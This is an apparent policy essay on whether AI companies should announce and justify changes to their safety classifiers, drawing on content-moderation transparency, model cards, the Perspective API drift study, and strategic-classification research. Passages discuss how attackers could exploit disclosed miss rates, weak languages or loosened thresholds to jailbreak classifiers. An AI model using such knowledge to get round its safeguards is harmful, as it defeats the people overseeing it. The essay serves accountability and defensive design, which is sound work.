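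A company must also act on the results of appeals. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (Oversight Board, 2024) describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly added to a list of images for automatic removal. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon on the list until the Board took up the case. A rule that triggered a review when, say, half of 50 appeals succeeded would have caught the error.

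Appeals can also reveal what kind of mistake a classifier makes. Following another of the Board's recommendations, Meta let people explain their posts when they appealed. In February 2024 it received over seven million appeals about hate speech, and eight in ten people who appealed chose an explanation. Of those, a third said they had been joking and a fifth said they had wanted to raise awareness. AI companies could collect similar explanations from users whose requests they block, although an attacker could lie, for example by claiming to be a nurse.

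### What European law makes platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act turned some of these practices into duties. It requires most online services to publish a report on content moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms every six months. A report must describe what automated tools the company uses and why, with indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and any safeguards against mistakes. It must also give the number of complaints and how often the company reversed its decision. The largest platforms have to break down their accuracy figures by EU language, the kind of breakdown Meta refused to give Warren.

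Under the Act, a platform that restricts a user's post must explain which rule or law the post broke, what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. It can't leave complaints entirely to automated systems, so in the EU the automatic rejection of the Al-Shifa appeal would probably have been unlawful. Platforms also send these explanations, called statements of reasons, to a public database, where researchers can count daily automated removals. Researchers might detect a new threshold from a sudden jump in removals, though a surge in harmful posts could cause a similar jump.

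None of these duties requires a company to announce a threshold change. The Act does require companies to describe their moderation tools in their terms of service and to tell users about significant changes to those terms, but a company can halve a threshold without changing the terms. California's AI law has a similar gap.

Periodic averages can also hide a change. Suppose a platform removes one million posts in the first three months of a six-month reporting period, 5% of them wrongly. It then lowers its threshold and removes two million in the next three months, 15% of them wrongly. The report would give an error rate of about 12%, and readers couldn't tell that the rate had tripled to 15%.

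Reports became easier to compare in early 2026, when companies began publishing them in a standard format set by the European Commission, with common categories for removals, complaints, reversals, and the use of automated tools. Meta's reports also give the number of requests from EU governments to act on content, by country and type of violation. However, to match the European timetable, Meta moved its own voluntary reports from quarterly to half-yearly. They still give figures for each quarter, but the public may now wait longer to see the first sign of a change.

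The Santa Clara Principles come closer to what people need to know about threshold changes. Civil-liberties groups and academics published these voluntary standards in 2018, asking companies to publish figures on removals, notify affected users with reasons, and offer a real appeal. Under a 2021 revision, companies should also report the accuracy of their automated systems, including how it changes over time and differs between languages and types of content. A company that followed this would have to show its error rate before and after a large recalibration, even if it never published the threshold itself.

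### What Anthropic reports under the same law

Anthropic now files a report under the Digital Services Act too. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, but only for the Claude.ai features that fall within the Act. The Act mainly covers material that users store or share through a service, so it probably doesn't apply to a private answer that a biology classifier blocks. Anthropic says the Commission's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

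In its overview, Anthropic explains that its classifiers are Claude models prompted or trained to detect particular violations, and that several can monitor a conversation at once. It also says that it checks for known images of child abuse and blocks certain web addresses in search results. The overview gives no thresholds, miss rates or history of changes, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic had loosened a weapons classifier during those eight months.

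Anthropic's voluntary figures on account bans are more informative. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). People appealed 3.5% of bans, close to the rate for YouTube's removals, and about 11% of appeals succeeded. The page has no such figures for blocked or rerouted requests. If users could appeal a fallback and Anthropic published how often those appeals succeeded, outsiders could check its claims about false positives after each recalibration.

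### Where the comparison fails

A removed post still exists, so the Oversight Board could watch the hospital video, compare it with the rules, and order Meta to restore it. The delay did some harm because news loses value with time, but Meta could largely correct the mistake. Meta can also take down a harmful post it missed, even if some people have already seen it. An AI company can't recall a dangerous answer, so restoring the old threshold protects only against later requests.

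Posts are also mostly public, so Human Rights Watch could collect examples and the BBC could measure engagement without Meta's help. Conversations with an AI model are private, so independent researchers can't sample them to see what a new classifier lets through. They can still send their own test prompts. Whether the company should publish more to help them, and whether that would also help attackers, are separate questions.

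Measuring prevalence wouldn't work well either. If 0.07% of views go to violent content, a sample of 100,000 views will contain about 70 examples, enough to notice a large change, but if one AI request in a million is dangerous, a sample of 100,000 requests will usually contain none. An AI company would have to review about 70 million requests to find 70 dangerous ones, and it would need reviewers who could recognise them. Prevalence is also a less useful measure of harm for AI, because one success by a capable attacker could matter more than thousands of failed attempts.

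Content moderation is therefore a good guide to disclosing false positives, which users can complain about and the company can correct, but a poor guide to loosening a safeguard against weapons. Meta could raise its thresholds, watch prevalence for a few months, and lower them again if the results were bad. An AI company that waited for such evidence might get it only after someone had used a dangerous answer, so it needs to test what the new classifier misses before making the change.

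## How model cards and release notes record changes

The main public record of an AI model is its model card, which companies now often call a system card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Developers would publish one or two pages with each machine-learning model on what it is for and how well it works. For a classifier, they would state any decision thresholds and explain why they had chosen them. A digital card would ideally include a slider so that readers could move the threshold and see the error rates change. Developers would also list the different error rates and explain which they had tried hardest to reduce. A company that followed this proposal for a safeguard classifier would already be disclosing and justifying its threshold.

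The paper includes two sample cards. The one for a smile detector lists a threshold of 0.5 and four error rates at that threshold, all between 4% and 14%. The other is for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a Google service that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. This card reports a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes sense because the tool's customers choose their own. It also compares two versions of the classifier, the first of which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Because the versions differed so much, Mitchell and colleagues argued that developers should update a card with every new release.

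### What current cards report

Model card templates still call for thresholds. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), for example, includes a template with instructions to describe thresholds and the rationale for them. System cards for frontier models can run to hundreds of pages, but they tend to report how well a safeguard performed without giving the threshold used.

According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI reported in its 2025 card for the o3 model that a monitor for biological risk caught 98.7% of red-teaming examples and missed four. Those figures imply about 308 examples, and with a sample that small, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Readers would also need the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since a monitor that flagged nearly everything could catch as many of the examples.

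In its model card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, but readers can't tell how much more likely.

### Addenda, new cards and changelogs

OpenAI mostly records changes in addenda, separate documents that supplement an existing card. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, saved a copy of OpenAI's safety page from 19 August 2026 that listed eight addenda and updates. Seven introduced a new model or product, such as GPT-5-Codex. The eighth was about sensitive conversations, the subject of OpenAI's October 2025 model update. An addendum would suit safeguard changes well because it leaves the original card intact and gives the change its own date and evidence, but OpenAI seems to use the format mainly for launches.

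Google's cards for new models include comparisons with earlier ones. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how companies document changes after release, reports that the Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives the differences in refusal rates and safety results from Gemini 3 Pro. Such comparisons can record differences between models, but a filter change made between two launches has no obvious place in either card.

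Anthropic has sometimes revised a model card after release, as it did when it made Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research visible. Anthropic listed this change seventh in the card's changelog, after entries on mislabelled figures, formatting and the spelling of "behavior". A reader who skimmed only the first few entries could have mistaken the revision for routine proofreading.

For the August biology change, Anthropic instead published a news post and appears not to have revised the card, even though the change affected far more users. A company can reasonably leave a launch card unchanged, since it records what the company tested and believed at launch, but the card then needs a prominent link to later changes. Otherwise, a customer who opens it in October to find out what Fable 5 blocks will read about the June classifier and have no reason to look for a post from August.

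### How well companies keep the records up

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition of the best-known survey of AI companies' openness, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Much of the drop may reflect a different set of companies and harder questions, since only nine indicators stayed the same. But some companies did publish less. For example, OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 card how classifiers and human reviewers enforced its usage policies, and wrote much less about this in its o3 card.

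All 13 companies received the point for having a change log. Six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not published rules for how they number and retire versions. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well their mitigations worked, and no company published enough for outsiders to reproduce the tests.

The perfect score for change logs means little, because a company earns the point however incomplete its log is. Abraham and Bucknall looked more closely at the logs' contents at nine companies that sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software call a model.

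| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Keeps a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in the changelog | 2 |
| Offers the changelog in a form that software can read | 2 |
| Names the exact model version it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its safety tests | 0 |

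One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence behind each score. The study could count only what outsiders can see, so a low score doesn't mean a company keeps poor internal records.

The last two rows matter most for safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers use dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which of these produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the version behind its results. It stated in its Opus 4.7 card that it had tested the final released version, though some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several versions, including some with safeguards removed.

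A model's exact version doesn't identify the classifier used with it. Five of the nine companies let developers "pin" a version so that the model won't change, but a pinned model can start refusing different requests as soon as the company replaces a classifier. Safeguards also vary by seller. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service by default adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Chatbot users get even less information than developers. None of the seven companies in the study with a chatbot disclosed exactly which version it was running, and only Mistral included chatbot changes in its changelog.

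Companies don't always publish a model card on time, even for a launch. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford (2025). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that 13 organisations had made uneven progress in publicly documenting their models' effects, while companies increasingly shared information in private.

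In a 2024 remark that Willison quotes, OpenAI's Ted Sanders defended thin release notes. Sanders wrote that training a model is often "more discovery than invention", and that OpenAI didn't want to create false confidence with a shallow account of what had changed. His argument is fair for a new model, which may behave differently in thousands of ways nobody has noticed yet. The argument is much weaker for a safeguard classifier, because it has a narrow job and the company can compare it with its predecessor on the same prompts before release.

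### What unannounced changes did to research

Perspective API, the subject of one of the first model cards, later became an example of what happens when a classifier changes without notice. Many researchers used it to measure how often language models produce toxic text, usually counting text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted old text to the service to see whether its scores had changed.

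In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences that its creators had scored by 2020 and split into prompts and continuations. The number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The text and the threshold were the same, so the drop came from changes to the classifier.

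That fall was probably larger than it would have been on an ordinary website. The dataset was built to contain far more high-scoring sentences than normal text does, and some of those sentences scored high only because the old classifier had made a mistake. Almost any new classifier would have scored them lower.

The other two tests don't have this problem, because nobody had picked the text for its scores. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by how often they produced toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' original answers in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. On the benchmark's main toxicity measure, 13 models got different results, and 24 changed rank as a consequence. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its answers counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

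Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored published results for UDDIA, a method of making language models less toxic. Within months of publication, its worst-case score, the average of the most toxic of 25 answers to each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The original paper had taken its scores for rival methods from earlier work, which used an older version of Perspective. When the researchers rescored all the methods together, the rivals' scores fell too, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the original paper.

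They found no announcement that explained these shifts. Perspective's maintainers had a mailing group for updates, but warned that they couldn't announce every update and that scores might change without notice. The new classifier may well have been better, since the old one could have flagged many harmless comments. The damage came from researchers comparing old scores with new ones without knowing that the scoring had changed. A website that hid every comment scoring above 0.5 might also have started hiding fewer comments, although its owners had changed nothing.

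OpenAI gives developers a similar warning about its moderation tool, which scores text for categories such as violence and self-harm. The company explains in its guide that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them over time. The warning is honest, but developers can't tell from it when to recalibrate. If they knew when the model changed, they could rerun their tests then, instead of testing indefinitely or accepting that their thresholds may be outdated.

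### Records that people can use

Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that providers number their versions and notify users consistently. An AI safeguard needs its own version number, separate from the model's. If each answer carried both numbers, a developer whose application suddenly got more refusals could see that the model had not changed but the biology safeguard had moved from version 7 to version 8. A researcher could report both numbers with an experiment, and later readers would know whether the results still applied.

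The company could number every recalibration, including minor ones, and enter it in a dated log. Abraham and Bucknall propose something close to this. Under their proposal, companies would have to log any change to a component, such as a classifier or a routing rule, within a fixed period, and a large shift in refusals on a standard set of prompts would require a full re-evaluation. They warn that companies might tune their systems to the standard prompts, and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. A log this complete needs to mark material changes so that readers don't miss them, as they easily could in the Fable 5 changelog.

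Old versions of the documents should stay online so that readers can still see each replaced passage. Old classifiers are harder to keep available. Researchers would benefit from still being able to use the 2020 version of Perspective, but a company can't let customers choose among versions of a weapons classifier, because attackers would choose the weakest. It can keep the old classifier privately for comparison and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor with access could later confirm that the stored classifier is the one the company had used. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version this way and keeps old ones available.

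The log should also be available as a feed that software can read. A hospital that uses a model for clinical questions could then rerun its own tests automatically whenever the biology safeguard changed, instead of relying on staff to notice a blog post. Two of the nine companies in the study already offer such a feed for their changelogs, so adding safeguard changes would be a small technical step.

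### Outside trackers

Some outsiders keep records of what companies publish. ConductAtlas saves copies of company pages, gives each one a timestamp and a hash, and compares it with the previous copy. If a company rewrote a promise about its safeguards without announcing the change, a tracker like this could show the old and new wording.

Many of the changes ConductAtlas catches are trivial. On 5 September 2026, it recorded that OpenAI had removed several system cards from its safety page. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), the cards were still available behind a new "Load more" button, and it rated the change low-severity. ConductAtlas also logged a new version of the GPT-5 card's page in which the visible difference was a list of suggested articles.

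A more serious limit is that trackers only compare text. If a company halves a classifier's threshold without editing its web pages, a tracker records no change. To detect such a change, an outsider has to test the system itself, for example by sending the same few hundred borderline but harmless questions every day and counting the refusals. A sudden drop would show that the safeguard had changed, but not whether it now missed dangerous requests more often.

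Such testing may also breach companies' terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad bans on using the service to compete with them. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among the reasons, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want regulators to protect people who test these systems in good faith for research or auditing, if they publish their methods and notify the company.

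## How much to publish: the case for and against

Outsiders can count refusals, but only the company knows what it changed, why, and what its tests found. Some arguments for publishing this information support disclosing more of it than others do. Most of the objections justify withholding particular details, but not saying nothing at all.

### Arguments for disclosure

Developers and researchers rely on a model behaving as it did when they tested it. An unannounced safeguard change can undo their work, as happened to researchers who relied on Perspective API. The company should announce each change, whether it loosens or tightens a safeguard, because doing so takes almost no effort. A general warning that safeguards may change isn't enough, because it doesn't tell people when to retest. This argument supports only announcing changes, not explaining them, because people can rerun their tests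 without knowing the company's reasons.

One argument for publishing more is that the public bears some of the risk. When a company loosens a safeguard against weapons, people who never agreed to the change may be harmed. Anyone who puts others at risk owes them an explanation, so the company owes the public its reasons and the evidence behind them. This argument assumes that the change adds risk, which is doubtful because a better classifier can block less without missing more. But the public can't tell whether that has happened unless the company publishes some information about what the classifier misses.

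Most people couldn't interpret a miss rate. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that few people understand encryption either. Everyone still benefits from openness about it because experts can examine the systems everyone uses.

Commercial pressure is a reason to let outsiders challenge the company's reasoning. A company loses business when its safeguard blocks harmless requests, but it bears only part of the harm from dangerous requests that get through. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats organisations that run automated decision systems as agents of the public. An agent can use secrecy to hide choices that serve its own interests.

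On the hypothetical service described earlier, the strict setting blocked 35,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it caught. Suppose each mistaken block costs the company 10 cents and the user 10 cents, and each dangerous request that gets through does $10,000 of harm on average, a tenth of which falls on the company. Catching one more dangerous request then costs the company and its users $7,000 in total and prevents $10,000 of harm, so the strict setting is better for society. But the company alone spends $3,500 to save $1,000, so it does better with the permissive setting and could choose it without anyone acting in bad faith.

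Companies sometimes resist these incentives, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so the incentives don't prove that any particular loosening was wrong. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose a presumption that the operator can rebut. If a system's errors lean heavily in one direction, the operator would have to explain why, and disclose more if the explanation isn't good enough. Because dangerous requests are so rare, a safeguard's false positives will nearly always outnumber its misses, so a more useful warning sign is a recalibration that cuts false positives sharply while misses rise.

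A company also has to keep its earlier claims accurate. A published block rate describes one version of a classifier, so once the company deploys another, it should either retest and update the claim or withdraw it. This argument is hard to reject because it relies only on ordinary honesty. But like California's ban on misleading statements, this duty could encourage companies to publish nothing unless they also have to publish certain figures.

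Disclosure can also help other developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models in internal use, argues that outside experts can use details about safeguards to find weaknesses. If one company disclosed that reducing false positives had made its classifier worse in some language, others could check for the same fault. But more detailed disclosures could also be more useful to attackers, and companies could share the details privately instead. This argument therefore supports disclosure to other developers more strongly than disclosure to the public.

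### What attackers would learn

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it would help attackers. If they learn that a safeguard has become weaker, they know when and where to try, and exact settings would help them adjust their attempts. More attacks would succeed, so on this view the company should say nothing. Anthropic used a similar argument about probing to defend its hidden limits on AI research. The argument holds for some kinds of information, but not everything a company might publish would be equally useful to attackers.

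Attackers can often tell that a company now blocks less by counting visible refusals and fallbacks, as outside trackers could. Measuring what the classifier now misses is much harder, since it takes a representative set of dangerous prompts and experts who can judge the answers, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Without a notice, a determined attacker might lose a few days, while the public would probably never find out about the change.

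This reply is weaker for narrow changes. If a company relaxed its rules on a single toxin, attackers might not find out for months, and a public notice naming the toxin would save them the search. The notice might also tempt people who would not otherwise have probed the system. The company could reduce both problems by saying only that it had changed its toxicology rules.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, considers whether attackers strike once or repeatedly, what they learn from each attempt, and whether they share it. By these criteria, secrecy about blocking works poorly, because attackers can try repeatedly, learn something from each refusal, and share jailbreaks online. Secrecy works better for surveillance, which Swire treats separately, because an attacker learns nothing when the company quietly logs a conversation for review. A company therefore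 has a better case for hiding how it picks conversations to review than for hiding that it blocks less.

An exact threshold would be most useful to an attacker who could see the classifier's scores, but users normally see only whether the system acted. The public would learn little from it either, since a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing after the classifier is retrained. A company can keep this number secret with almost no loss of accountability.

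Error rates are far more informative, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing them raises no legitimate concern about gaming. That seems right for an overall miss rate, but less so for a detailed breakdown for a safeguard against weapons. If the breakdown showed a high miss rate in one language, attackers would know to use that language.

The best evidence for the objection comes from software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed only in a limited way. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary on a London School of Economics blog. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. A company that published examples of what its new classifier misses might see a similar effect. But a notice that the company now blocks fewer biology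 questions gives attackers less specific information, so the study is only weak evidence against such notices.

### Security through secrecy

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who might find the flaws. A safeguard that works only as long as nobody notices a recalibration is weak whether or not the change is disclosed.

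Kerckhoffs's principle applies less well to learned classifiers than to ciphers. A modern cipher combines a public design with a secret key that users can replace if it leaks, but a classifier has no such key. Its weaknesses lie in its learned parameters, and an attacker with a copy could look for them in private without risking an account ban. Retraining may not remove them all, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Hall and colleagues note that publishing the metrics an AI system optimises can make the system less useful, a problem with no good parallel in security. The principle is therefore a good reason to test a safeguard as if attackers knew its written rules, but not to publish the classifier itself.

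### Research on published decision rules

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people respond to published rules as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and "Contestant" alters their details if acceptance is worth more than the effort and expense of doing so. For example, if a school favours children from homes with many books, parents can buy books that nobody will read. Jury does best by expecting this and setting a stricter rule.

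A company could do the same. If rewording lowered a request's danger score by at most 0.2, a company that wanted to block every request with a true score above 0.5 could openly set its threshold at 0.3. It would also block harmless requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.5, much as Anthropic does with its safety margin.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions, though they accept that it may sometimes be necessary. Later work found that secrecy can make decisions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define a "price of opacity":

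price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess at a hidden rule − error rate when they respond to the published rule.

Secrecy can help in some cases, but it can also do a lot of harm, even when people guess the decision rule well. Small errors in their guesses can lead many qualified people to make the wrong adjustments, and the decision-maker can't predict what they will do. In experiments with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections.

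Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In some of the worst cases, the decision-maker makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes, where γ is the factor by which people discount each older rule. If γ is 0.9, the decision-maker makes ten times as many.

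These results don't apply directly to AI safeguards. Shao and colleagues assume that the decision-maker learns the right answer after every case, whereas an AI company rarely finds out what its safeguards missed. Rewording a prompt also takes almost no effort, and nobody can guarantee that a jailbreak will lower a score by no more than 0.2.

Cofone and Strandburg list four conditions for harmful gaming: the rule relies on an imperfect proxy for what it is meant to measure, people can change the features it uses, the change is easy, and the change doesn't make them more deserving. A disguised request for weapons advice meets all four, so gaming is a much stronger objection to disclosure for AI safeguards than for most decisions about loans or jobs.

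Publishing part of a rule can work better than publishing all or none of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that partial information can help qualified people pass without helping unqualified people enough to pass too. A list of permitted uses might work this way by telling a nurse which questions the model will answer.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), a decision-maker announces several possible rules and then applies one of them. In one simulated task, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one announced rule to 99.2% with three. Keeping only the cutoff secret had a limited effect, which is another reason to doubt that a secret threshold provides much protection. However, the people in the model are cautious and alter their details only if doing so would satisfy every possible rule. An attacker who can try again after a refusal has little reason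 to be cautious, so either kind of secrecy would probably deter attackers less than it does in the model.

### Delay, clutter, rivals and misleading numbers

A duty to explain changes could slow urgent fixes if the company had to publish its justification first, because attacks using a known jailbreak would continue while staff wrote it. The company could instead be allowed to act first and explain afterwards. Anthropic has proposed starting preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and a duty to publish its reasons a week later wouldn't delay them. A company chooses when to loosen a safeguard, so it can prepare that explanation in advance.

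A duty to disclose and justify changes could also discourage improvement. If a company has to defend loosening a safeguard in public but not leaving it alone, it may cautiously keep a classifier that wrongly blocks biologists. The tests should add little to the company's burden, since it ought to run them anyway, but publicity might add more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that disclosure can damage a company's reputation, and that companies may not want to reveal results that point to inadequate safeguards. The public has most reason to see those results. A company would have less incentive to keep over-blocking if it also had to report its false positives.

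Announcing every adjustment would bury the important notices, but a log in which the company marks the material changes would avoid this problem.

Another objection is that disclosure could reveal trade secrets to rivals, which would weaken the incentive to invest in better safeguards. Cofone and Strandburg reply that secrecy benefits society only if innovators couldn't otherwise recover their investment, and that error rates reveal no trade secrets. A classifier's training data and parameters deserve more protection. But Anthropic has already published how one of its systems combines the scores of two classifiers, including the exact weights. It would be hard to argue that a miss rate reveals more.

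Error rates can mislead without context. A classifier that blocks 99% of easy attacks may be worse than one that blocks 90% of hard ones, and a company that wants a good score can choose easy prompts. Comparisons between companies are therefore unreliable, but the choice of prompts matters much less when a company tests its own old and new classifiers on the same ones. Cofone and Strandburg would treat a company's having no error rates to publish as a warning in itself.

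### Do loosening and tightening deserve the same duty?

Loosening a threshold so that more dangerous requests get through shifts risk to people who may never use the model. They can't see the change or avoid the risk by switching providers, and the company can't take back a dangerous answer. These are good reasons to require evidence about the dangerous requests the safeguard would miss before the change takes effect.

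Tightening a threshold mostly hurts users, who can see that the model has refused and can complain or go elsewhere. The company can also reverse the change. Explaining it afterward is usually enough, especially if the company is responding to an attack.

Tightening a safeguard can heavily burden a few people, such as toxicologists or speakers of a language the classifier handles badly. Such small groups have little influence as customers, and they can't tell from a refusal whether the company blocked them by mistake or on purpose. Some safeguards also hold back competitors, as critics said of Anthropic's limits on AI research. A company that tightens a safeguard should therefore say which uses the change affects, why it made the change, and ideally when it will review it.

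Requiring evidence only when a company loosens a safeguard, and not when it tightens one, would create a problem if companies could choose the label. A retrained safeguard can block fewer requests overall and still catch more attacks, or block more and catch fewer. A company could therefore avoid having to show evidence for a loosening by blocking more harmless requests elsewhere. It would be safer to require companies to publish both the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless requests blocked for any material change, and to let the direction of the change affect only the deadline.

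### Options between openness and secrecy

| What the company publishes | What readers can judge | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and reason | Whether the aim is sensible and whom the change affects | Little, if the description is general |
| Ranges for misses and false positives | Roughly how much protection and usability changed | Little, unless the ranges single out a weak topic or language |
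| Technical details after a delay | Whether the company understood and fixed a problem | Less than from immediate publication, if the fix works |
| Nothing; full details go to a regulator | Only whether they trust the regulator | Nothing, unless the details leak |
| The classifier, its threshold and examples of misses | Nearly everything, if they have the expertise | A great deal |

Announcing only the direction of a change and the reason for it takes little time or effort. Anthropic did roughly this for biology in August, and also published its figure for how much fallbacks fell. This gave readers enough to debate whether the company should answer more medical questions, but not enough to judge how much risk the change added.

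Error ranges would help with that if they were narrow enough. A range as wide as "fewer than one in 20", xAI's target, could hide a large rise in misses. A company could instead publish a limit on the change, such as "at most 1.2 times as many misses as before on the same prompts". It could also publish its worst result for any topic or language without naming the topic or language, so that readers would know how bad the weakest spot was but attackers would still have to find it.

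Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, offers a model for delayed publication. It gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix reaches users in time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix; otherwise it publishes at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). Since July 2025, it has also given public notice, on a trial basis, within about a week of reporting a flaw. These notices name the vendor and product and give the dates of the report and the deadline (Schneier, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed reports sent to Apple a few days before.

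Willis (2025), who announced Project Zero's trial, hoped that early notice of vulnerabilities would help fixes reach users sooner. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, he also said it wouldn't help attackers, because the team holds back technical details until the deadline. Schneier had mixed feelings about the policy.

An AI company could similarly announce a safeguard change at once and describe the weakness behind it later. But a fixed delay before publishing the details suits software better than classifiers. A software patch usually fixes a specific flaw, whereas a retrained classifier may still miss variants of the same jailbreak. The jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. The company might have to test for variants and warn other developers before it published the details. It has no such reason to delay announcing that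 it has loosened a safeguard.

Giving full details only to a regulator makes more sense for AI safeguards than for most software. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* argues that openness helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make sure they install a defence. An AI company can install a new classifier on its own service and discuss the technical details privately with a regulator. But it can't warn thousands of customers about a change without also warning any attackers among them, so it has to announce the change publicly, even if it keeps the details private.

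If a regulator received everything and the public nothing, people would have to trust the regulator as well as the company. Cofone and Strandburg warn that such intermediaries can have their own conflicts of interest. They also suggest phased disclosure, where worrying results in the first round lead to a demand for more detail. For example, if a company's published range allowed for a doubling of misses, it might have to publish how it ran the tests and why it accepted the result, and show the regulator the missed prompts.

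## Who should review a change, and when

A company that keeps its miss rates private can still show them to someone who did not make the change. The table compares five possible reviewers.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety board | Everything | Low, since its members are employees | Hours or days | As much as the chief executive allows |
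| Company board or trust | What staff send it | Partial | Days or weeks | Strong in principle, but only if someone asks it |
| Government institute | What the company agrees to share | High, though governments have their own interests | Hours for a quick attack, weeks for a full test | None if testing is voluntary |
| Independent evaluator | At best, nearly the same as staff | Depends on its funding and personal ties | Weeks or months | None, but it can publish criticism |
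| Bug-bounty researchers | The system as a user meets it | High, though the company sets the rewards | Slow and unpredictable | None |

Only an internal board can keep up with every adjustment. OpenAI has one, the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews its Safeguards Reports. Members of such a board work for a company that loses customers over false positives, so they should at least not be the people who tuned the classifier.

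At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes to the policy's text, including typo corrections, but not the loosening of a biology classifier.

Bounty researchers are good at finding attacks that insiders haven't thought of, but they can't measure a miss rate. Anthropic now has a faster alternative, an automated red-teaming system. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the system met the company's goal of matching or beating the hundreds of people in its bug bounties, although Anthropic judged the comparison itself. The system makes it realistic to attack a new classifier before release.

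### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic's policy requires external review in two situations. One is when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition.

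The other situation is when the Trust requests a review, which may stay private. Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers in April 2026.

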